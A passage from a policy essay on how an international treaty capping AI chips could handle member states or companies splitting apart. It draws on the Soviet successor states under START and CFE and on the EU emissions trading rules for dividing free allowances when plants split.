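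The draft would be in serious difficulty if one of those two countries broke up, because each has a veto and no article says whether the successors would share it, inherit one each or lose it. A note on START describes the treaty's parties as the United States and "the Soviet Union (and later, the Russian Federation)". That leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also became successors. Russia, the largest successor, did not simply take over the Soviet Union's place under either treaty.

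Waiting for everyone to agree would also be more dangerous with chips than with conventional arms. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Nearly seven months passed after the Soviet Union ended before its successors began applying the CFE Treaty. In that time, a new state outside a compute agreement could build a large data centre, and it might already have inherited several. An agreement could close this gap by binding successor states to the old total from their first day and letting them negotiate their shares afterwards.

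Scher and colleagues' draft would put some pressure on a new state to join, because only members may own or operate AI chips that could help build superintelligence without supervision. The CFE Treaty put no such pressure on the Baltic states.

None of this is necessary when a company splits. The government that issued the company's quota can divide it by ordinary law, and other countries have no reason to object if the national total stays the same.

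### Rules written before a split

The European Union's emissions trading system already has rules for quota holders that split or merge. Factories and power plants in the system need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and some receive part of their allowances free. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331* (2019) sets out what happens to the free allowances when a plant splits or merges with another.

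A split means that one plant becomes two or more, with separate permits and different operators. Each new operator reports its data. The national authority then works out how active each part of the old plant was during a set period of past years and divides the free allowances in proportion. If one unit accounted for 70 percent of the activity at a plant with 100,000 allowances, its new operator gets 70,000. The Commission then reviews the result.

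The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019) gives the example of a plant that splits in 2022. Both new plants recalculate their activity for 2014 to 2018 as if they had always been separate, and their histories must add up to the original plant's. The original regulation, preserved on the UK government's legislation website, also required the total allocation to be the same before and after. The EU deleted that paragraph in 2024 but kept the division by past activity. The Commission said experience had shown that rules including those on mergers and splits could be simplified.

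These rules avoid most of what made Tashkent difficult. Operators know the method before they know who will gain from it, an authority can decide when they disagree, and small plants cannot hold out for more. A plant that closes stops receiving allowances, whereas nobody had decided what would happen to Russia's tank quota if Russia left the treaty. The European Commission added the provisions in 2018 to deal with problems it had met in the trading period then under way.

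The allowances are also tied more to the plant than to the company. Two plants count as merged only if they are technically connected, stand on the same site and share a permit. When two companies merge but their plants stay separate, no allowances need to be divided or combined. Most company mergers would likewise leave a compute quota tied to data centres unchanged.

The method still divides by past use, which in the example comes close to dividing by location. West would get about 600,000 chips and East about 100,000, whatever their needs. Past activity is also a poorer guide for data centres than for cement works, because a site that was empty three years ago may now be among the largest in the country. A factory that gets too few free allowances can buy more, so a bad division costs it money. Under a hard cap on chips without trading, anyone given too small a quota would have to switch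 some chips off.

Companies might also split to collect an allowance meant for newcomers or to fall below a threshold. Under the EU guidance, authorities should check that the same operator is not running both new plants. Scher and colleagues include a similar safeguard, which forbids members to break up clusters to escape monitoring.

For countries, the hardest part would be getting such a rule into a treaty. The EU can impose one on factories, but no authority can impose one on the United States or China, and neither is likely to sign a clause about its own breakup. They might accept a clause that doesn't mention breakups. It could provide that if any territory leaves a member's jurisdiction, the chips there stay under the agreement, the old total still applies, and each new government is responsible for a share of that total, based on the latest register, until all the members approve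 a different share.
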